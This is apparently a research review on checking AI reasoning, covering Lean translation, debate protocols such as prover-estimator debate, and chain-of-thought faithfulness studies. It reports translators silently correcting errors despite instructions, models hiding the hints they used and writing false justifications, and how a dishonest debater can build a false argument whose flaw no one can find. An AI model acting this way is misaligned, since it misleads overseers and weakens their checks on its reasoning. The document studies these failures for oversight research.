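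Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. Its opposite, error induction, turns a valid step into a false formula. They call any other change of meaning semantic drift.

To measure the first two, they took 12,784 steps from maths solutions that people had marked as free of errors. A language model made a small change to each step to make it wrong, and a panel of models judged that 97.8% of the changes did so. Eight translators put both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or disprove each result. If the prover could prove the translation of a broken step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error.

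In one case, the step assumed that 3^*x* = 5, and the altered version replaced the original's 45 with 51. The translator declared *x* a real number for the original but a whole number for the altered version. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumption is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

All four translators built specifically for Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to silently correct errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think its training is the likely cause, since developers train such models to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors less often.

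These tests give only a lower bound on unfaithful translation. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would pass them all, even though its formulas would contain none of the steps' content.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) used their system to translate students' linear algebra proofs into Lean step by step, and experts compared each translation with the original. The translation changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (just under 2%) and 22 of the 117 wrong steps (19%). It was therefore about eleven times as likely to misrepresent a wrong step, which is the kind a checker is meant to catch.

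Sometimes the cause was Lean itself. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the next step might multiply two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Such a product can't be written in Lean, so the translator restored the transpose to get the code to compile, even though it had been instructed to preserve students' mistakes.

The system also rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, or about 4%. One false alarm is enough to flag a whole proof, and the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. In a transcript of 10,000 correct steps, the same rate would produce about 400 false alarms.

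### Checking the translation

One way to catch an unfaithful translation is to translate the formula back into words and show it to the person who wrote the step. In Guo and colleagues' study, students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations. But they looked first at steps marked as errors, and sometimes missed a wrong translation because the system had marked the step as verified. This method also requires someone to read every step, which formal checking is meant to avoid.

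A language model can also check the translation. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a model score each translation from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the original reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. This takes little effort, but the reader has to trust another model's judgement of the text.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) also uses an ordinary program for this check. The program analyses the English sentence by fixed rules and accepts a formula only if it matches a reading the rules allow. An ambiguous sentence can have several acceptable formulas, and the program abstains when it can't decide. On three established benchmarks and a new set of deliberately difficult cases, the verdicts it gave were almost always right. When it screened translations before a logic solver used them, every answer the system gave was correct.

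The program can also help a model repair a bad translation. Its feedback raised the share of successful repairs from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest acceptable reading raised it to 62.6%. However, two of the established benchmarks, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, consist of artificial problems in simple English, such as "every zumpus is a yumpus". Clinical trial reports use far more varied language, so the program would probably abstain much more often on the caffeine review.

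### Whole proofs in Lean

In a complete Lean proof, far less of the translation has to be faithful. The kernel checks the whole chain of reasoning from the axioms to the theorem, so a step silently corrected in translation can't make a false theorem pass. People only have to confirm that the final statement, including its definitions, matches what they meant.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens of text, or roughly 200,000 for each of the proof's 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, which makes it more than five times the size of Mathlib,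 the main community library it builds on.

The agents followed a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995. That proof was 129 pages long, but it relied on a lot of earlier mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. People occasionally set priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Before an agent tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

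Smaller projects take far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a result about sums of three primes, in three days.

The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Running a proof through separately written checkers reduces this risk, and Anthropic used two.

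Errors in a long proof can be hard for people to find, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. When Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians examined it intensively for two months before they found a critical gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. Lean doesn't accept a proof until someone has filled every gap, including steps that a human reader might skip because they look obvious.

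Some proofs are too long for any one person to check this carefully. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof is about 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*.

The Fermat and Vinogradov projects suggest that machine checking is now practical for at least some important mathematics. But the agents in both projects had a published human proof to follow and exact definitions for every concept, neither of which exists for the caffeine review.

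### Judgement, facts and steps with no translation

A translator can write "this trial has a clear methodological flaw" as a formula, and Z3 can then derive that the review should exclude the trial. But Z3 can't determine whether the trial is flawed, whether it began on 3 March, or whether the published report contains a misprint.

Formal logic can still reduce human work by separating such premises from the reasoning built on them. In the example above, someone could approve the six-week rule and the definition of a week once for the whole review. They would then need to confirm only the two dates for each trial. Debate or spot-checking could reduce the work further by selecting which premises people check.

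Some reasoning doesn't fit this pattern because its conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. A hundred good trials may make it likely that caffeine improves learning, but they don't logically imply that it does. Ling and colleagues kept their method in ordinary language partly because moral reasoning and words such as "likely" are hard to express in program code. A program can check the statistics in parts 3 and 4 of the caffeine plan, but someone still has to decide whether a random effects model suits these trials.

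Other steps have no usable translation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tells its translator to leave a step blank if the available vocabulary can't express it. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of their 15,082 original steps, about 15%, because they only introduced notation or definitions and contained no claim to prove. On the remaining steps from the harder problems, three of the four specialised translators failed to produce valid Lean at least 10% of the time.

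With LogicTrack, between 19% and 55% of steps still didn't pass, depending on the model. Even at 19%, people would have to check 1,900 steps in a transcript of 10,000, which would take about 32 hours at one minute per step, compared with 167 hours for checking every step. They would also need to check a sample of the steps that passed, because Z3 gives a silently corrected step the same verdict as a sound one.

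## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can reduce a long transcript to one step for a person to check, but only if the opponent knows which step to name. Doubly-efficient debate ensures this by requiring the full transcript, which for some tasks would be far too long to write. Extending debate to those tasks raises the still-disputed question of whether an honest critic can find the error in a false argument with about as much effort as the liar spent making it.

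### Arguing without writing out every step

Recursive debate starts from a claim instead of a transcript. Alice supports her claim with a few subclaims that together would establish it. Bob picks the subclaim he thinks is false, Alice supports it with further subclaims, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model reviews the change and reports that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes the step that calls a library (code written by someone else), and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of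 the library. A person can quickly check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

The larger the argument, the smaller the share of it that the debaters have to write out. With ten subclaims at each split and four levels of splitting, the full argument has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the debaters write only 40 subclaims and the judge rules on one. This works only if Bob chooses the right branch each time. If only one of the bottom claims is false and Bob has to guess, he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it.

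### What went wrong in the physics debates

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The questions were about physics, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

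An obfuscated argument is long, and a few wrong steps make it invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

False arguments whose flaw nobody can find are surprisingly easy to construct. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts it and repeats the procedure many times. If the answer is wrong, many of the subclaims will be false, and the debater can build on them without needing to know which ones they are.

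Researchers already knew that debate could fail when perfect play takes too much computation. They then found that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, and that a judge could hardly tell the resulting argument from an honest one. A dishonest critic can also claim that a true argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost always right if it is dishonest.

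Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones. They considered length, but the honest arguments were also long. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. In those two arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about a bottom-level claim was over whether its probability was roughly 100% or 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

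Another proposed sign of a dishonest argument, that it doesn't reflect how the debater reached the answer, can also appear in honest arguments. An honest expert often relies on intuition built up over many problems, and has to construct a different argument for a judge who lacks that intuition.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false without knowing why

We can know that a conclusion is false for reasons unrelated to the argument for it. For example, dividing 2^(*n* − 1) by an odd prime *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves 4, so we know that 15 isn't prime without having to find its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests of the same kind work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast general way to find the factors of such numbers.

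Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Bob runs a primality test and learns that she is wrong, but he can't say which range to dispute unless he can factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss this way.

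The same thing could happen in a literature review. Suppose the caffeine review pools 1,024 trials, and Alice claims that all of them are genuine, but exactly one used invented data. Both models have seen enough data to recognise from the overall pattern of results that one trial is fake, but they can't tell which one or explain the pattern to a judge.

Alice splits the trials into 32 groups of 32 and says that every group is genuine. As far as Bob knows, each group has a 31/32 (about 97%) chance of being genuine. When he picks one, Alice splits it into single trials, each with a 99.9% chance of being genuine. If Bob guesses both times, the judge sees the fake trial in one debate out of 1,024. In the rest, the judge examines a genuine trial and rules for Alice, although her claim is certainly false.

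Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must either be small enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong (the same idea as robustness in spot-checking). They had hoped debate could verify arguments far too long for the debaters to write out. They now expect debaters with realistic computing power to be limited to roughly the class MA, the problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast randomised program can check.

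They consider this a practical problem because an expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer and still be unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

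Before the debate, the designers choose the number of levels *d* and a number *ρ* (rho), which sets how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors in its parts. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice receives 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) if it matches her answer.
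2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A rule agreed in advance, such as "most of them must be true", gives the answer to the claim once the answers to the subclaims are known.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. For three subclaims, that means eight probabilities.
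4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim, divided by *ρ*^*k*. Here *k* is *d* for the first split and 1 for the last. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
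5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After *d* splits, Alice says in which direction Bob is wrong about the last subclaim, and a person judges it. Her reward is the difference between the person's answer (1 or 0) and Bob's probability, positive if she named the right direction and negative if she didn't.

The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. Step 4 tests whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims are consistent with what he said about the claim itself. The possible reward grows by a factor of *ρ* from one level to the next, so Alice can make up for all her earlier losses by exposing Bob late in the debate.

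Suppose the question is whether most of 12 trials found a benefit from caffeine, and eight of them did. Alice truthfully says yes. Let *ρ* be 4 and *d* be 1, so that the subclaims are the individual trials and a person judges one of them. The table shows Alice's average reward for three of Bob's strategies.

| Bob's strategy | Opening draw | Consistency test | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
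| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Says 0% for the claim, then tells the truth about the trials | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Says 0% for the claim and keeps his estimates consistent with it | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, Bob has to pretend that at most six trials found a benefit. To keep his error on any one trial as small as possible, he denies two of the eight at random, which gives each trial a 75% probability of having found a benefit. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. The person confirms that the trial found a benefit, and Alice receives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Bob therefore loses four times as much by lying as by telling the truth. If Alice had falsely answered no, an honest Bob would have kept her reward at zero.

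### Why hiding the flaw stops paying

In the example with the fake trial, Bob says there is a 0% chance that all 1,024 trials are genuine. When Alice splits them into 32 groups, he says that exactly one group contains a fake and that each group is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his 0%, so he passes the consistency test. He then spreads the chance of a fake evenly over the trials in the group Alice picks, so he gives each trial a 1,023/1,024 chance of being genuine.

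Alice now has to say in which direction Bob is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 1/1,024 in nearly every debate but loses almost 1 in the rare debate where she has picked the fake. Her average reward is zero whether she says "too low" or "too high". Bob defeats the false claim without finding the fake trial.

This works only because Alice doesn't know where the fake is either. If she did, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain almost 1. A commenter raised this problem when the protocol came out. Irving replied that the protocol is meant for two copies of the same model, or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, the argument fails.

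The main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, applies when Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up on all but a small fraction of questions, and when all her splits meet the stability condition explained below. Her average reward for honesty is then at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by *ρ*^(*d* + 1), plus a small margin *η*. This holds even if her argument isn't stable. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 1, an honest Alice who is always right earns at least 0.0625, while an Alice who is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.05 plus *η*.

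Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two parts into a result about training. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. If the conditions hold up to a tolerance *ε*, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly at any such equilibrium, or more than 95% when *ε* = 1%. For actual training, they suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

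However, the equilibrium must be very precise. With *ρ* = 4, five levels and *ε* = 1%, the theorem applies only if neither model could gain as much as 1/409,600 by playing differently, although the final human judgement alone can be worth nearly 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked. Her reward is informative only if Bob is close to his best response, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward.

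### How much work Bob has to do

In the fake-trial example, Bob's probabilities were easy to work out. In general, he may be unable to solve the subclaims, but the proof shows that he only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

The construction starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some simple test that consults Alice can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers with an average advantage of at least *δ*, the construction adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference. It repeats this until no such test remains. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to 9 × 2^*q*/*δ*². With three subclaims and *δ* = 0.1, that is at most 7,200, however hard the subclaims are. Bob's final strategy consists of these corrections. He can compute each one by consulting Alice's strategy, so his effort is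 a limited multiple of hers.

Nobody can run this construction, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves that a good strategy of limited size exists for Bob, but training has to find that strategy some other way.

The multiple can also be enormous. The bound on Bob's effort is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 1,536 for three subclaims but about 825 billion for the 12 trials above. The bound also grows with 1/*η*², and the theorem is useful only if *η* is smaller than the reward for honesty. By this bound, the protocol takes less computation than writing out the whole argument only if *ρ*² is smaller than *q* and the argument is deep. These are worst-case figures from a proof, so a trained Bob might need far less computation.

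Prover-estimator debate does make it easier to learn from debates. In ordinary recursive debate, if Bob has to guess among 12 subclaims at each of five levels, he catches a single flaw about once in 250,000 debates. With *ρ* = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, debates to produce a useful signal.

### Stability and the 2026 correction

A split is *ρ*-stable if the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. This must hold for every *ε*, however the errors coincide.

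For the 12 trials, *ρ* is 4. Reversing the majority takes at least two errors among the eight trials that found a benefit. If two of those eight are wrong each time, chosen at random, then each trial is wrong a quarter of the time and the majority is wrong every time. For a rule that requires all 32 groups to be genuine, *ρ* is 32, because a single error reverses the result. If that error falls in a random group each time, each group is wrong only 1/32 of the time.

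*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which Bob could estimate each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. In the version of July 23, 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem by defining stability through marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without assuming anything about the others.

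The two definitions differ in how they treat errors that occur together. Suppose Bob may be off by at most 1%. If this limit applies to each conditional probability, he can't make the second trial much more likely to be wrong when the first one is. The chance that at least two of the eight trials are wrong is then at most 0.27%. If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, he can say there is a 4% chance that two random trials are both wrong. Each trial is still off by just 1%, but the majority is wrong 4% of the time.

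Bob can spread a lie in this way because only the marginal probability of the chosen subclaim carries over to the next level. The corrected definition covers such lies, so fewer arguments meet it.

### True arguments that fail

The protocol can reject a true argument if it is unstable. Suppose all 1,024 trials are genuine, and Alice says so. Bob can still claim that one is fake and spread his doubt as before. With *ρ* = 4 and two levels, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/64, but she earns only 1/1,024, which is hard to distinguish from the zero she would earn by lying. Setting *ρ* to 32 would restore the guarantee, but the guaranteed minimum would be only 1/32,768.

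Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because instability can make a true argument fail but doesn't help a false one. This is most obviously a problem for mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. They suggest that future protocols could have the models prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the subclaims that rest on evidence.

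Alice can make an argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. As with repeated answers from one model, the vote doesn't help if the pieces share an error, such as when they all come from the same flawed data set. When an argument relies on voting, independence matters for safety as well as usefulness, but the protocol doesn't check it, so someone has to establish it separately.

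Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who also researches debate, asked why, since the new protocol confines the problem to completeness.

Barnes answered that the problem had always been one of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the long, honest arguments that look like them. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original examples.

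Barnes saw two remaining hopes, and Irving agreed. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because models can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The other is that a new protocol might detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to find a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but can't tell which range contains the factors of a large number.

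### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that covers the same class of stable problems but requires less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above *ρ*, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that affect the result most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

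For the 12 trials, Bob would pick one of the eight that Alice says found a benefit. If her claim of a majority is false, at least two of the eight answers must be false, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With two levels and *ρ* = 4, this lower bound is 1/16, and 47 debates would catch a liar with about 95% probability. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim.

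This protocol works for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, Bob and the judge together must answer on the order of *ρ*^*d* questions about human judgement, even if they can see Alice's whole argument. To be right 90% of the time about the 1,024 trials, they would have to examine at least 819.

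So an honest critic can't always be as efficient as a liar. But the proof treats human judgement only as an oracle. A critic who understood the subject well enough to predict where errors occur could do better, and Barnes hopes a protocol can exploit this.

### Trying it with real models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with 3B and 8B models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

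Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the models held three debates on every claim in a batch. Guan and Hou updated Bob every round to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his stated probability and the judge's answer. They updated Alice every fifth round, using reinforcement learning to reward her for exposing Bob's errors and for splits that led to correct answers.

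Neither model learned much. Bob's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and the 1B version's accuracy stayed near 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far her behaviour had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better, although the 8B model trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3B model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% even though he could see the passage.

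Guan and Hou say the models fell into degenerate strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their measurements look more like a failure to learn any strategy, since Alice had barely changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Bad subclaims made the judge's answers unreliable, which gave Bob poor training data. Bob's erratic estimates gave Alice little to learn from.

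They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The models were tiny by 2026 standards and struggled to split a claim sensibly, even leaving strategy aside. Bob's training also departed from the protocol, because he learned from the judge's answers to the subclaims instead of from the debate's rewards. This should have made his task easier, but it wouldn't be possible where people can't judge the subclaims.

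The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing time and built no arguments with hidden flaws. They recommend first using claims that a program can check, then training Bob alone until his probabilities are reliable, and only then testing both models on hidden flaws. In the exchange with Barnes, Irving similarly complained that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

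## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a critic that found every flaw in a transcript would be checking only what the solver wrote. Sceptics object that a model may reach its answer one way and write down another. If so, checking the text doesn't check the computation that produced the answer.

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but the answer may already have been determined before the first step. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls such reasoning "post-hoc" and describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the last eighteen probably didn't determine it.

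### Hints that models don't mention

By planting a hint in a question, researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions something they know influenced its answer. In the experiment mentioned at the start, which Anthropic published in April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. After confirming that the models used the hints, they counted how often the written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the prompt said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

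Anthropic then trained Claude on harder maths and coding problems, rewarding only right answers. This made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another test, Anthropic trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification instead, such as a long argument that fish causes cancer.

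Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. The rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

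These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate also depends on which text the verifier sees. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning, but in only 28.6% of their final responses.

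### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs where both questions could have the same correct answer. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

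In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south" means little for places on different continents.

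A model can contradict itself by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points, and its errors went in that same direction. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

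Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in Anthropic's study and almost perfectly faithful in this one. But Anthropic's percentage covers only answers that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, most of which probably gave the model no reason to go wrong. Their test also misses any hidden influence that doesn't produce contradictory answers. They describe such consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

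A more innocent explanation for the contradictions might be that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the contradictions, because they could partly detect the bias in the model's internal activity before it began to reason.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

A more direct test is to alter a step and let the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the text, a wrong step should sometimes produce a wrong answer.

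von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine reasoning models and more than 1,100 problems in maths, science and logic, all of which the models could already solve. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a faulty step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from the altered text. In most conditions, nearly every problem still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Small models and early changes did somewhat worse.

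In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems and tested each kind of change to those solutions on 100 problems. A single arithmetic error lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Correct with sound steps (%) | Correct after an arithmetic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
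| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, the altered text contained the equation 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the text contained 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that this was a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and used 33 without identifying the error.

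### Why recovery is ambiguous

If someone edits the caffeine transcript so that a 28-day trial becomes a 42-day trial, and the model still excludes it, the verifier can't tell from the answer whether the model was using the text. The model may have reread the dates and corrected the error, which would mean that it was. Or it may have been going to exclude the trial regardless of its length, perhaps because the result was unfavourable.

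Some results in the study by von Recum and colleagues support self-correction. After most changes to their reasoning, the models wrote more sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no". A false fact also made the reasoning 11% to 66% longer for eight of the nine models, which suggests that they did not ignore it. Paraphrasing the earlier steps without changing their content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, so the text did influence the computation, partly through its tone.

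Other results suggest that the models didn't need the text. When Aravindan and Kejriwal deleted some of the steps and asked for the answer directly, accuracy fell by only two percentage points on average. When von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's altered reasoning, success depended almost entirely on which model continued it. The strongest of the three they compared succeeded on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever model had written the beginning.

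In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to tell the explanations apart by reading what the model wrote after the change. They sorted 21,238 continuations from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from 2024, into three groups.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change (%) | Error ignored (%) | Error corrected (%) | Error followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
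| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model followed errors far more often on tasks it found hard. Differences in the kinds of error each task received don't fully explain this. When the errors were all altered numbers, the share of errors it followed still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

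Sorting the recoveries into those that ignored the error and those that corrected it was much less reliable. A language model did the sorting, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Human readers agreed with each other far better, but they too could judge only from the text.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring a model as it works. On easy tasks the text carries no signal, and on hard tasks the error spreads before anyone can step in. Hard tasks are better suited to a verifier who checks the transcript afterwards, because an error that shapes the answer can be found there.

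Altering a model's written reasoning can change its answer even when the model isn't relying on the reasoning steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that altering the last steps of a solution had 19 times less effect after the researchers removed the sentence stating the final answer. Much of the apparent dependence on reasoning came from the model copying an answer it had just read.

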